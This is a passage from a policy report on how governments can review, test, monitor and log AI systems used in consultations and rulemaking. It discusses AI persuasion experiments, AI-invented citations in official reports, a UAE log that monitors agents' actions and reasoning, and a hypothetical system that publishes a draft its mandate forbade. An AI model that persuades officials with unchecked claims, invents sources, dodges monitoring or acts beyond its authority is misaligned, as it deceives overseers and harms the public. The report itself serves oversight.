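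Adding a person to an AI system doesn't guarantee a better result, even without such biases. Hill cites a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did not, on average, beat the better of the two alone, though the results varied by task. For a ministry, this weakens the case for human review as a way to improve accuracy, but it doesn't affect the argument from legitimacy.

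Most of the research Green reviews concerns tools that produce scores, alerts or matches. A language model gives an official an argument instead, and the evidence on how people respond to such arguments comes mainly from outside government. Hill mentions a 2025 survey in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but a survey can't show whether the confidence reduced the critical thinking or the reverse.

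### AI as a persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

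One group of persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. Accuracy mattered much less. Participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly any more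 likely to think their partner had made things up.

These results don't transfer directly to civil servants. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers who had nothing at stake in the policy and weren't acting as officials. An official usually knows the subject better, can look things up, and may have to defend her choice. Knowledge helped a little in the experiments, but the systems still had a substantial lead over human persuaders among better-informed participants, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among the less informed.

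On the other hand, a ministry that asks a system to "draft a recommendation" has asked for something close to persuasion. Such a system also tends to produce a long draft full of specific claims, even when it isn't told to win the reader over. Officials are probably less persuadable than the volunteers but not immune, and this evidence isn't enough to estimate the difference.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect a ministry's decisions, because an official who signs a draft the day she reads it decides while the effect is strongest.

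### Gemini and the transport rules

The US Department of Transportation provides the clearest public example of a plan that could leave officials with formal authority but little real control. Citing departmental records and interviews with six staff members, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to use Google's Gemini to write federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

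More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration in December 2025. According to one of them, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that staff could do the rest. He took a topic from the audience and had Gemini draft something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule and explains its reasons. One staff member recalled that the draft seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into the explanatory preambles "word salad" and wasn't much concerned about invented facts, because he expected staff to catch them.

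The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, gave the reasons for the plan at a January meeting. According to notes that ProPublica reviewed, he wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said. "We want good enough." Neither Zerzan nor the department responded to requests for comment, so the department's position is known only from these notes and what staff remembered.

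Some staff members objected that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Another said their job would be to proofread a machine's work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared using Gemini to having a high-school intern write the rules. Since the change of administration, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

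A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished at the time. Outside critics responded within days. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argued that an agency must independently confirm that the reasoning in a rule is complete and reliable, and that proofreading a draft may not meet this duty. Ascher, a lawyer at an advocacy group, acknowledges that the argument is untested.

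A better argument for the plan than "good enough" is that rules can take years, people may die while a safety rule is delayed, and much of a preamble is routine. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of administrative law, told ProPublica that it would make sense to try these tools, though with a lot of scepticism.

Even so, proofreading is the wrong check for a first draft. A proofreader can find a false statement, but she is much less likely to notice an alternative that the draft never mentions or an objection that it answers too easily. The plan also makes reviewing harder in the ways that Aghion and Tirole describe, because a smaller staff must check more drafts on shorter deadlines. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours a year to check ten rules, or 100 hours each. If it loses 7% of its staff and receives 40 drafts, it has about 23 hours for each.

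A tool that handles every stage would make checking harder still. *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, Skerry's article for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes SweetREX, a deregulation tool that an associate of the Department of Government Efficiency pitched to the US housing department. It could identify rules to abolish, draft the proposal, analyse the public's comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. It was still in development in August 2025, and the housing department has not said whether it used the tool. If such a tool misread an objection in the comments, it would base the final rule on the same misreading, possibly without anyone having read the objection.

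### What an effective review needs

The reviewer should form a view before she sees the output. The head of housing analysis could read 200 randomly chosen letters, write down the main themes, and only then open the system's summary. Psychologists call a step like this a "cognitive forcing function" because it makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI.

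Reading a few letters early can miss rare themes. If 40 of the 40,000 letters raise the problems of shared housing, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. Her reading prepares her to question the summary's account of the common themes, but she still needs the mandate's rule that the summary list every theme. When her notes differ from the summary, she should also investigate why. If she always assumes she is right, she may repeat the judges' mistake.

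*Rival options* make it harder for one fluent argument to determine the decision. Before the system recommends anything, it could set out the best case for and against each subsidy, at equal length. The ministry should keep these cases short, because the AI systems in the persuasion experiments lost their advantage when they had to write as briefly as people. But a single model may leave the same consideration out of every case it writes, and a second model may not be independent of the first. Somebody outside the process, such as a regional housing officer, should therefore be able to add an option.

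Reviewers also need the sources. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the principal can verify at once, from "soft" information, which she has to take on trust. They note that even an uninformed principal has some power if the information is hard, because she can refuse to approve any option until the adviser has shown that it isn't one of the harmful ones. A minister could likewise decline to consider a subsidy until the system has produced figures showing how it would affect the poorest tenants, with links to the data. The links help only if somebody opens them, and an official will learn more by checking three claims she picks herself than by checking the three that the system highlights.

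Time for review has to be in the timetable before the run starts. Otherwise every earlier delay will shorten the review, and the reviewer will get the draft the evening before the announcement. The ministry could set aside two weeks and agree to move the publication date if the draft is late. The reviewer should also have a night between reading the recommendation and signing it. Nobody has shown that waiting a night makes a persuasive text less convincing, but it gives her a chance to ask a colleague who hasn't read it.

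*Power to refuse* requires more than permission to disagree with the algorithm, which most of the officials in Green's examples had. The ministry also needs an alternative, such as a simpler analysis by its own economists or a later announcement, because a reviewer who can refuse only by embarrassing the minister will seldom do it. Nor is refusal realistic if her manager counts it against her.

The reviewer should record in her own words which option she chose, what evidence persuaded her, and what she rejected, because people rely less blindly on a system when they expect to explain themselves. On many forms, officials have to give reasons only when they depart from the recommendation, which makes it easier to agree. The ministry should require reasons in both cases and should not let the system draft them.

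The reviewer's freedom to overrule the system should depend on the question. If she thinks it has put a letter under the wrong heading, she should be able to point to the words that show it, since her hunch may be less accurate than the system's label. If she disagrees about how much an eviction matters compared with a rent reduction, she needs no such evidence and can refer the question to the minister, who must decide it under the mandate.

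### What the review costs

Serious review need not cancel the savings from using AI, though this is a common objection to it. Spending three minutes on each of the 40,000 responses would take officials 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. The review described above would take much less time, on the illustrative figures below.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read 200 random letters before seeing the summary, at three minutes each | 10 |
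| Open 120 of the letters that the summary cites, at three minutes each | 6 |
| Read 600 letters that the system filed under "other", at three minutes each | 30 |
| Compare the rival cases and question the analysts | 12 |
| Write the reasons | 2 |
| **Total** | **60** |

Sixty hours is 3% of 2,000. If the ministry also kept the narrow mandate, under which officials settle 4,000 uncertain labels, it would add 200 hours and bring the total to 13%. Checking by sample will miss some errors, but so would relying on a summary written by officials, as ministers have always done with 40,000 letters. Those officials got tired as they read and didn't all use the same headings.

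The objection is much stronger where checking the work means doing most of it again. Ascher thinks reviewing an AI-drafted rule properly could require about as much human judgement as ordinary rulemaking. Suppose staff spend 1,000 hours on a transport rule, 300 writing it and 700 working out what the evidence and the law support. A system that does 90% of the writing saves 270 hours, or 27% of the total. To save 80% or 90%, the department would have to cut deeply into the 700 hours in which its officials decide what the rule should be.

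A ministry that doesn't have enough hours for everything should spend them where (1 − α*e*)*B* is largest. In the housing case, that means the shortlist, the baseline and the weights between groups, not the labels. If the ministry can't find even 60 hours, it should let the system sort the letters and leave the recommendation to its staff. A minister who signs a recommendation that nobody has had time to question is letting the system choose the subsidy.

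## Testing and monitoring the system in use

A careful review shows whether one summary is sound. To decide whether to keep using the system, a ministry also has to know how often the system makes mistakes, whose letters those mistakes affect, and whether the error rate is changing. It can find this out by testing the system before use, running it alongside human staff for a time, keeping logs, checking samples of the output, and testing again whenever something changes.

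### Tests before use

The usual test of an AI model is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppliers often quote benchmark scores, and a buyer can easily mistake a high score for evidence that a system suits government work.

In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used theories of public administration to work out what a benchmark needs before its scores can support that conclusion. It should divide the work into meaningful tasks and connect them into a process, so that a mistake at one step affects the next. The tasks should be realistic, and they should be either tasks that public bodies do or tasks with the same requirements. The benchmark should also report what the system costs to run and whether it treats different groups fairly.

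The study, published in January 2026, examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found none that met all these criteria. Fairness was measured in 1.9% of the papers and cost in 20.7%, while 77.6% reported neither. Eight benchmarks tested whole processes specific to the public sector, but these were in judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so a ministry could not use them to judge how well an agent handles a consultation.

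Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model for most of the classifying, after refining its instructions against 54 papers that they labelled themselves. The model's labels matched theirs poorly on whether a benchmark tests a process, and it applied that label about three times as often as they did. They argue that when a classifier accepts benchmarks too readily, it is safer to conclude that none qualifies. That argument holds for processes, but the model labelled fewer benchmarks as concerning the public sector than they did, so there may be more than eight of those. The findings on cost and fairness look firmer, because the model's labels mostly matched the researchers' on both.

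A benchmark can help a ministry rule out a weak model, but for anything more the ministry needs its own test. ACUS's *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) advises agencies to test AI systems in conditions like those of real use, and suggests comparing them with the way the agency already does the job. A housing ministry, for example, could test a system on 1,000 letters from an old consultation that staff have already labelled. The sample should include bad scans, campaign letters, letters in poor English and a few with hostile instructions, and the ministry should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

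The test should also check whether the system's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, because a mandate may depend on it. The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes an attempt to use the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers to identify doubtful labels. The model assigned a probability close to 100% to every label the developers tested, including those that people judged wrong. With such a model, a rule that refers letters labelled with less than 95% confidence to an official would refer almost none. The department suggests that future versions could have several models label the same response and flag responses on which the models disagree.

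### A trial beside human work

In a trial, people and the system sort the same responses, and evaluators compare the results. The British government has run such trials of CAT and of Consult, a tool that several public bodies have used. Both tools propose a list of themes. Officials revise the list, and the tool then marks which themes each response mentions.

Evaluators usually report an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an official finds that a letter mentions rent and damp, but the system labels it only "rent". Everything the system found is right, so its *precision* (*P*) is 1. It found one theme of two, so its *recall* (*R*) is 0.5. The score combines them:

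F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = (2 × 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

The evaluators then average the scores for all the responses.

CAT scored 0.75 against people who had labelled the responses without seeing its answers, and 0.93 when researchers started from its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. People tend to accept labels they are shown, which may explain part of the gap, but the two tests also used different questions.

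Some of the Department for Transport's other figures also suggest that reviewers tend to follow the tool's labels when they see them first. The figures are values of *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, where reviewers saw CAT's labels first, people agreed with the tool at 0.92 but with each other at only 0.75. On a question about transport strategy that people labelled independently, they agreed with the tool at 0.60 and with each other at 0.77. Each comparison used only 50 responses. On eight larger sets, labelled independently by paid online workers, people agreed with CAT about as well as they agreed with each other, so the tool's good results don't all come from reviewers following its labels.

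Consult's largest published trial has the same weakness. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool, reports that 125 people checked its labels on 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. When a response had one reviewer, that reviewer left the labels unchanged 73% of the time. When it had two, they agreed completely with each other 65% of the time. The team concludes that Consult matched the reviewers better than they matched each other.

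That comparison is biased in the tool's favour because every reviewer started with Consult's labels. If two reviewers each independently leave 73% of responses unchanged, they will both leave the same response unchanged only about 53% of the time. People who correct the same draft labels will often differ more from one another than from the draft, so the result is weak evidence that the draft was right.

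For letters from a campaign website, the trial's results changed sharply between rounds. In the first round, which had two reviewers for each response, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second, with one reviewer for each response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the two rounds together "sufficiently encouraging" but doesn't explain the increase, which may depend as much on the reviewers as on the tool. A ministry that expects hundreds of campaign letters should find out why the score rose before relying on Consult.

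Consult did less well in its first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives it a score of 0.76 and reports that it ranked the themes in almost the same order as the expert reviewers. A British government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult later scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a call for views about the water industry, where human reviewers scored 0.74 when compared with each other.

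A minister may care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, and in the disability trial the reviewers' changes moved themes by only half a place on average. But that average excludes any theme with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. In a consultation with 40,000 responses to one question, a theme could appear in almost 2,000 of them and still be excluded. The reviewers found that 4.5% of responses raised something that wasn't on the list of themes. The same share of the invented ministry's responses would be 1,800.

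Finding themes is harder than applying them. In the independent test, CAT working alone found 124 of the 165 themes people had identified. Half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human list, and the evaluation doesn't show which of these people had overlooked and which were trivial or invented.

In its own trial, the housing ministry should have two officials label 500 letters without seeing the system's labels or each other's. At three minutes a letter for each official, this takes 50 hours of staff time. The ministry could then compare the three sets of labels and read the letters on which they differ, since an official may be wrong rather than the system.

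### Logs and the Emirates' control tower

Once the system is in use, the ministry depends on its log to find out what happened. The UAE, which wants AI agents to run half of its government services, has the most ambitious official plan for logging. Gulf News reports that the government has built a "control tower" that every AI agent in the federal government must connect to. According to Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, it records every action an agent takes and "every specific thought". AI systems and people continuously audit the records to make sure agents stay within their authority.

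A central log has advantages over separate records. A ministry that keeps its own records can lose them or choose not to check them, and it can't see that an agent in another ministry has the same fault. Records of actions are also good evidence because they can show which files an agent opened, which tools it used, which actions the software blocked, and who approved each request.

The reasoning that a language model writes out as it works is less reliable. Caputo warns that such systems can give plausible reasons that did not determine the result. Auditors should still read this text, because an agent that writes about avoiding a check deserves attention even if the text does not accurately describe how it reached its result. But they should not treat the absence of such a passage as proof that nothing is wrong.

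Logs are also poor at showing what a system missed. If the housing ministry's system never noticed that some tenants live in shared housing, the log will show only that it opened and labelled their letters, as it was permitted to do. The log also can't show how much the agent's summary influenced the minister.

The volume of records is another problem. If the system makes five entries for each of 40,000 letters, the log has 200,000 lines, and an official would need about 556 hours to read it at ten seconds a line. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and an AI auditor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same things. Al Olama gave no figures for how many agents the tower monitors or how often an audit has stopped one, so it is too early to say how well the tower works.

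For each label, the housing ministry should record the letter's number, the versions of the model and the instructions, the time, and any change an official made. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through, the ministry could then find which letters the new one had labelled. The ministry should not copy the letter's text into the log, because many letters describe the writer's health or debts and more people will have access to the log than to the inbox.

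The log should also cover the reviewers. Caputo suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, or who never overrule the system. In the disability trial, the median review took 19 seconds, but reviewers spent more time on longer responses. Responses reviewed in under five seconds averaged 14 words, while those that took over a minute averaged 70. Speed is therefore a useful warning only when auditors compare it with the length of the text.

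A lack of corrections could also mean either that the labels were right or that the reviewer missed the errors. If the system gets 99% of labels right, even a reviewer who catches every error has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to correct in 100 letters. The ministry could test its reviewer by planting 20 wrong labels among the letters she reviews, counting how many she catches, and then correcting any she misses.

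### Checking a sample of the labels

Suppose the invented ministry's system has labelled all 40,000 responses. An official picks 300 at random and finds that every label is right. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. She can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong, or 400 responses. (Dividing three by the number checked gives almost the same answer.) If three of the 300 labels were wrong, the upper bound would rise to about 2.6%, or just over 1,000 responses.

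The calculation assumes that she notices every error. If she sees the system's label before reading each letter and catches only half of its mistakes, finding no errors in a sample of 300 rules out only an error rate above 2%, or 800 mislabelled responses. She should therefore label the letters herself before seeing the system's labels.

A sample with no errors also reveals very little about small groups. Suppose 200 of the responses came from people living in hostels. A sample of 300 would include about 1.5 of these on average, and there is a 22% chance that it would include none. The system could mislabel all 200 and still have an overall error rate of 0.5%, which is within the 1% limit.

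The ministry therefore has to sample such groups separately. If an official checks 60 of the 200 hostel responses and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that no more than eight of the 200 are wrong. At three minutes per response, this check takes three hours. Reading all 200 takes ten hours, but the extra time is worth spending to be certain about a group that the ministry could easily overlook in the subsidy.

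To sample a group, the ministry has to know who belongs to it. The disability consultation asked people whether they had a health condition or disability, and Consult's scores were almost the same for those who said yes (0.819) and those who said no (0.815). CAT's developers also looked for differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent pattern of lower accuracy. But the 1,200 people in that test came from an online research panel. Only 11 were 70 or older and only seven had no formal qualifications, so the developers could not analyse either group. A ministry worried about elderly tenants or people who struggle to write would have to do its own check.

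Sampling should continue after the first good result, because later responses may differ from earlier ones. Officials had to begin work on the disability consultation before it closed, so their themes might not have suited later responses. The Incubator for AI checked another 200 responses to each question after the closing date and got a score of 0.849, which suggests that the themes still fitted. In the housing ministry's case, a campaign group might send most of its letters in the final week, and weekly samples would reveal a problem with them that a sample drawn at the start would miss.

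### Invented references

Officials have no correct label to compare with a system's policy analysis, so they have to check the analysis piece by piece. They can start by checking whether its sources exist. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte had to give the Australian government a refund because a taxpayer-funded report contained AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. The report cited academic works that do not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the court judgment it named. Officials could have caught these errors by looking up each title and searching the judgment for the quoted words.

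The same check, looking up each citation, would have worked in South Africa. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, reports that the government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. At five minutes each, an official could have looked up all 67 in less than six hours.

George also describes the *Make Our Children Healthy Again* assessment, a US government report on children's health that cited studies that do not exist and misattributed others. Dozens of its footnotes contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. A text search would have found the markers in seconds, but this check doesn't work if someone has deleted them. Someone would have had to open the misattributed studies to find those errors.

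Checking a sample of footnotes can show that a document has errors, but it won't find all of them. According to one count that George cites, a threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. An editor who checked 30 at random would have had about an 81% chance of finding at least one. Checking all 492 would take 41 hours at five minutes each. Software can check whether links work and titles exist, so people can spend their time checking whether the sources support the claims.

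That second check matters because a real source can still be the wrong one. KPMG, another consultancy, withdrew a report on AI agents in 2026. GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, had found that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the source. GPTZero has a commercial reason to find such errors, but several organisations named in the report, including Britain's National Health Service, also said that the report's claims about them were untrue or misleading. Calling each organisation before publication would have caught those claims, even where the footnote looked sound.

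Officials who can't check everything should begin with the citations that a decision legally depends on. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a US federal judge found the health department had based its teenage pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The false citations appeared where the law required evidence. If a lawyer had listed the findings the law required and asked to see the study behind each one, the department would have discovered the gap before the court did.

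*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases of AI-generated text or citations slipping into official or nearly official documents. George cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, a model since superseded, invented about a fifth of its references and did worse on specialised topics. Caputo rightly points out that error rates have been falling and that people make mistakes too, but the output of newer models still needs a five-minute check, especially on obscure subjects, where a reader is least likely to recognise a false title.

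### Checking the rest of the analysis

Software other than the AI system should rerun every calculation. An analyst also has to check what each figure means, because a claim can be misleading even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose the housing ministry's system reports that 62% of respondents support subsidy A. The labels show 17,360 supporters among the 28,000 people who expressed a clear view, which is 62%. But another 6,000 people answered the question without choosing a side. If they are counted as respondents, support falls to 51%.

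The analyst should then check whether the conclusion holds when she makes small changes to how she asks. The Department for Transport found that minor changes to CAT's instructions altered its results, and that results also varied between identical runs, so it averaged the results of its theme-finding test over five runs. CAT also shuffles the responses, because their order can affect what a model identifies. The housing ministry could run its comparison ten times, changing the wording and the order of the subsidies but not the facts. If subsidy A comes first in six runs and B in four, the analyst should tell the minister that the system does not rank the subsidies consistently, rather than report only the last run.

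The mandate already requires varying the assumptions, which is a different test from varying the wording. The ranking may properly change with a different forecast of evictions, but it should not depend on the wording.

Missing options are hard to find by reading the analysis, so the outsiders who may add options should each list ways to help renters before seeing it. Officials can also search the letters for proposals. If the system left out any option found in these ways, it should be able to identify the objective that ruled that option out.

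Public bodies must also be politically neutral, a requirement that few private companies face. The analyst could test for slant by changing only the politics of a request, asking for the same comparison on behalf of a minister from each main party and checking whether the facts, options or stated costs change. She could also have the system summarise 100 letters from landlords and 100 from tenants, matched for length and detail, then count how often the summary quotes each group and how often it adds words such as "claims" or "admits" to each group's statements.

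These tests are useful for finding differences in treatment that need an explanation, but equal treatment doesn't prove that an analysis is neutral. The evidence may favour one side, and a system that gave every argument the same space would then mislead the minister. The tests work best when officials with different political views read the results, because people seldom notice a slant they share.

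### A dossier for each system

Test results are of little use if nobody can find them when a tenant challenges the policy two years later. Caputo proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the evidence and reasons that courts use to review an agency's action. The proposal doesn't depend on American technology, so ministries in other countries could keep the same kind of file.

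| Part of the dossier | What the invented housing ministry might record |
|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | Labels responses, compares subsidies and drafts a recommendation. The minister decides. |
| Data | The responses and the rent and eviction figures. The supplier has not fully disclosed its training data. |
| Performance | Error rates from the trial and later samples, overall and for each group |
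| Stress tests | Results for hostile letters, bad scans and duplicates, with any faults that remain |
| Monitoring plan | How many labels officials check each week, and what result stops the run |
| Explanations available | Links from each claim to the letters behind it, and a warning about the model's stated reasons |
| Change log | The date of and reason for every new model, instruction or data source |
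| Governance | Who owns the system, who may change it and who may pause it |
| Supplier | The ministry's rights to audit the system, and what the supplier keeps secret |

The section on the system's role would have to record whether reviewers use their discretion in practice, as well as whether they have it on paper. This is a good requirement, because it would make the ministry put its override rates where outsiders could find them. People could also challenge a decision by pointing to a defect in the dossier, such as a known fault that nobody had dealt with. (How far courts should trust an agency that keeps a good one is a separate part of Caputo's proposal.)

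Caputo would match the detail in a system's documentation to the stakes. He says that a system recommending the denial of disability benefits needs extensive documentation, while one that sorts incoming mail does not. The housing ministry's system sorts incoming mail, but the result determines what the minister believes 40,000 people said. Caputo's mail example is therefore misleading for a consultation, and the ministry should decide how much to record based on what depends on the sorting.

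### When an update needs new procedure

A model can change after it has passed every test. The supplier may retrain or replace it, and the ministry may alter the instructions or add data. ACUS warned in 2020 that such changes can make earlier evaluations out of date. CAT's developers had to rewrite their instructions and repeat their tests when they upgraded its models.

A fresh test is enough for most updates, but some change the policy that an agency is in effect applying. If a new model refuses far more applications under the same written rule, applicants face a stricter rule although nobody has announced one. Caputo would therefore require extra procedure when a change is *material*. He gives four things to look for:

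- **Outcomes:** the system approves or refuses a noticeably different share of cases, or the results shift between protected groups.
- **Reasoning:** different factors drive the output, even if the totals stay the same.
- **Populations:** the system gets better or worse for some groups of people.
- **Architecture:** the agency has moved to a fundamentally different kind of system.

After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the change's expected effect. These steps are less demanding than the full American procedure for making a rule. But if the change alters the standard the agency applies, Caputo thinks the agency has in effect amended its rule and must follow the ordinary procedure for an amendment. He compares this with the existing requirement that agencies take new comments when a final rule differs too much from the proposal.

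Full procedure is required only for material updates because agencies would keep using old and faulty models if every update needed it, and could change policy by changing software if none did. But whether an update is material is a matter of judgement, and the agency that wants to install it will usually judge first. Caputo's suggestion that agencies set a threshold for changes in outcomes beforehand helps with this.

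Caputo suggests looking for evidence about a model's reasoning by comparing its internal activity on the same test cases before and after an update. This will often be impossible, because a ministry that uses a model through a supplier's online service usually can't see inside it. The ministry could instead change one detail in a test letter at a time and see which changes alter the label. This gives a rougher picture of what the model relies on.

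Changes for particular groups are easier to measure, but an average can hide them. Suppose the housing ministry keeps 1,000 labelled letters for testing, 100 of them in poor English. The old model labels 900 correctly and the new one 930, so the update looks like an improvement. But among the letters in poor English, correct labels fall from 88 to 80. With only 100 such letters, that fall could be chance. The ministry should test several hundred more of these letters before deciding, and keep the old model running if the supplier still offers it.

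None of this works unless the ministry knows when the model has changed. The contract should require the supplier to give notice, but the ministry can also check for changes by running the same 50 letters through the system every morning. Some labels will vary from day to day, so the ministry first needs a week or two of results to learn how much variation is normal. A sudden jump in variation after that is a reason to stop the run and call the supplier.

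### Public registers

A dossier helps officials, auditors and courts, and a register lets the public learn that a system exists. Britain publishes transparency records for individual tools. *Consult*, a record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes what the tool produces, how often people use it and how they review its results. It also states that the tool makes no policy decisions.

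A register can include a system but badly understate its role. In May 2026, the register's record for Consult still described the tool as being in early development, with a limited number of test users. By then, 125 people had used it to check labels on tens of thousands of responses about disability benefits, and the government had published evaluations of its live use.

Other countries' registers have different gaps. The American inventory lets readers count uses and compare agencies, but it leaves out defence, intelligence and much ordinary office software. Canada publishes its impact assessments, which explain how a department scored a system, but it requires them only for administrative decisions, so a tool that sorts a minister's letters could be missing from its list without breaking any rule. Britain's records describe a single tool more fully than an inventory entry does, but they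 may go out of date after they are written.

An auditor can't tell how complete a register of AI tools is just by reading it, so they need a second list to compare it with, such as the department's payments to software suppliers. If a department pays for 20 AI tools and has published records for 14, it should explain why the other six are missing. This comparison would miss free tools and AI features inside ordinary office software, so the auditor should also ask staff what they use.

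Keeping records up to date is easier to organise. A department could publish the date each record was last checked, and send the person responsible an automatic reminder whenever an entry is added to a system's change log. It could also put a warning at the top of any record that nobody had confirmed for six months.

Some of the dossier should be kept from the public. ACUS notes that too much detail can help people to game a system, at least in enforcement. If the housing ministry published the exact rule its system uses to detect duplicates, a campaign group could vary its letters just enough to make one opinion look like hundreds. The ministry could publish the purpose, the error rates, the affected groups and the name of the responsible official, and show the detection rule only to its auditors.

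## What happens when the limits are exceeded

Suppose the hypothetical housing ministry's system publishes its draft recommendation before the minister has approved it. The mandate forbids this, and the posting program was supposed to reject any text whose hash didn't match the approved version. But during a website upgrade, a technician replaced that program with one that posts anything saved in a folder called "approved", and the system could write to that folder. At nine on a Friday evening, the public website shows subsidy A as the ministry's recommendation.

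### Responding to a breach

The head of housing analysis or her deputy should pause the system at once, without waiting to learn what went wrong. The pause has to cover sub-agents and any actions waiting in a queue, or another document may appear an hour later. Pausing this system does little harm because nobody depends on its output from day to day. A system that pays benefits needs a fallback, such as repeating last month's payments, so that claimants don't go without money while it is off. Somebody should also save a copy of the page and replace it with a notice, because if the page vanished, readers wouldn't know whether subsidy A was still the plan.

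The next step is *revocation*, which means withdrawing a system's permissions, in law and in the software. The person who signed the mandate cancels it in writing, and technical staff cancel the credentials. Pausing the system is not enough, because it would have the same access when restarted. Cancelled credentials can also keep working for a while. For example, if a court database checks credentials only when a session opens, and sessions last eight hours, the system could keep reading eviction figures for up to eight hours after the cancellation. Staff should try the old credentials and confirm that every service refuses them.

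Before anyone repairs the faulty posting program, somebody outside the team should copy it, along with the log, the system's instructions and the model's version number. The ministry should write to the supplier the same evening, because the supplier may delete its records automatically after a set period. The ministry's log would show that the system saved a file to the folder, but what happened to the file after that would appear only in the website's records.

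Officials then have to find out what else the fault affected. If the technician installed the new program 12 days earlier, they must check everything it has posted since. They also have to find out who relied on the page, since a tenant may have signed a lease that she can afford only with subsidy A. The mandate requires the summary to link each claim to the letters behind it, so if outsiders could open those links, the ministry has also published people's names, debts and illnesses. Under the GDPR and its British version, it would normally have 72 hours after learning of this to notify the data protection authority, and it would have to tell the people concerned without undue delay if the risk to them was high.

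A correction should appear wherever the recommendation did, and the ministry should send it directly to councils, landlords' associations and tenants' groups. The correction won't undo the lease, and the law may give nothing to someone who relied on an official mistake, as Mr Pintarich found in Australia. The ministry should therefore consider compensation even if no court would order it. People who opposed subsidy A may suspect that the consultation was a formality, so the minister should consider the responses afresh and give reasons that don't depend on the leaked draft.

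The minister answers to parliament for the breach, although she didn't cause it. The technician's manager should explain why nobody tested the new program against the mandate. The head of housing analysis should answer for what she did once she knew, but not for the upgrade, which nobody told her about. The system should restart only after the minister has signed a new mandate and a tester has tried and failed to publish an unapproved text.

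### The humanities grants ruling

The ministry probably could not defend itself in court by saying that the AI system had published the recommendation. A US judge rejected a similar argument in May 2026, in a case about grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, an agency that funds research in subjects such as history and literature. The government had cancelled more than 1,400 of the grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025.

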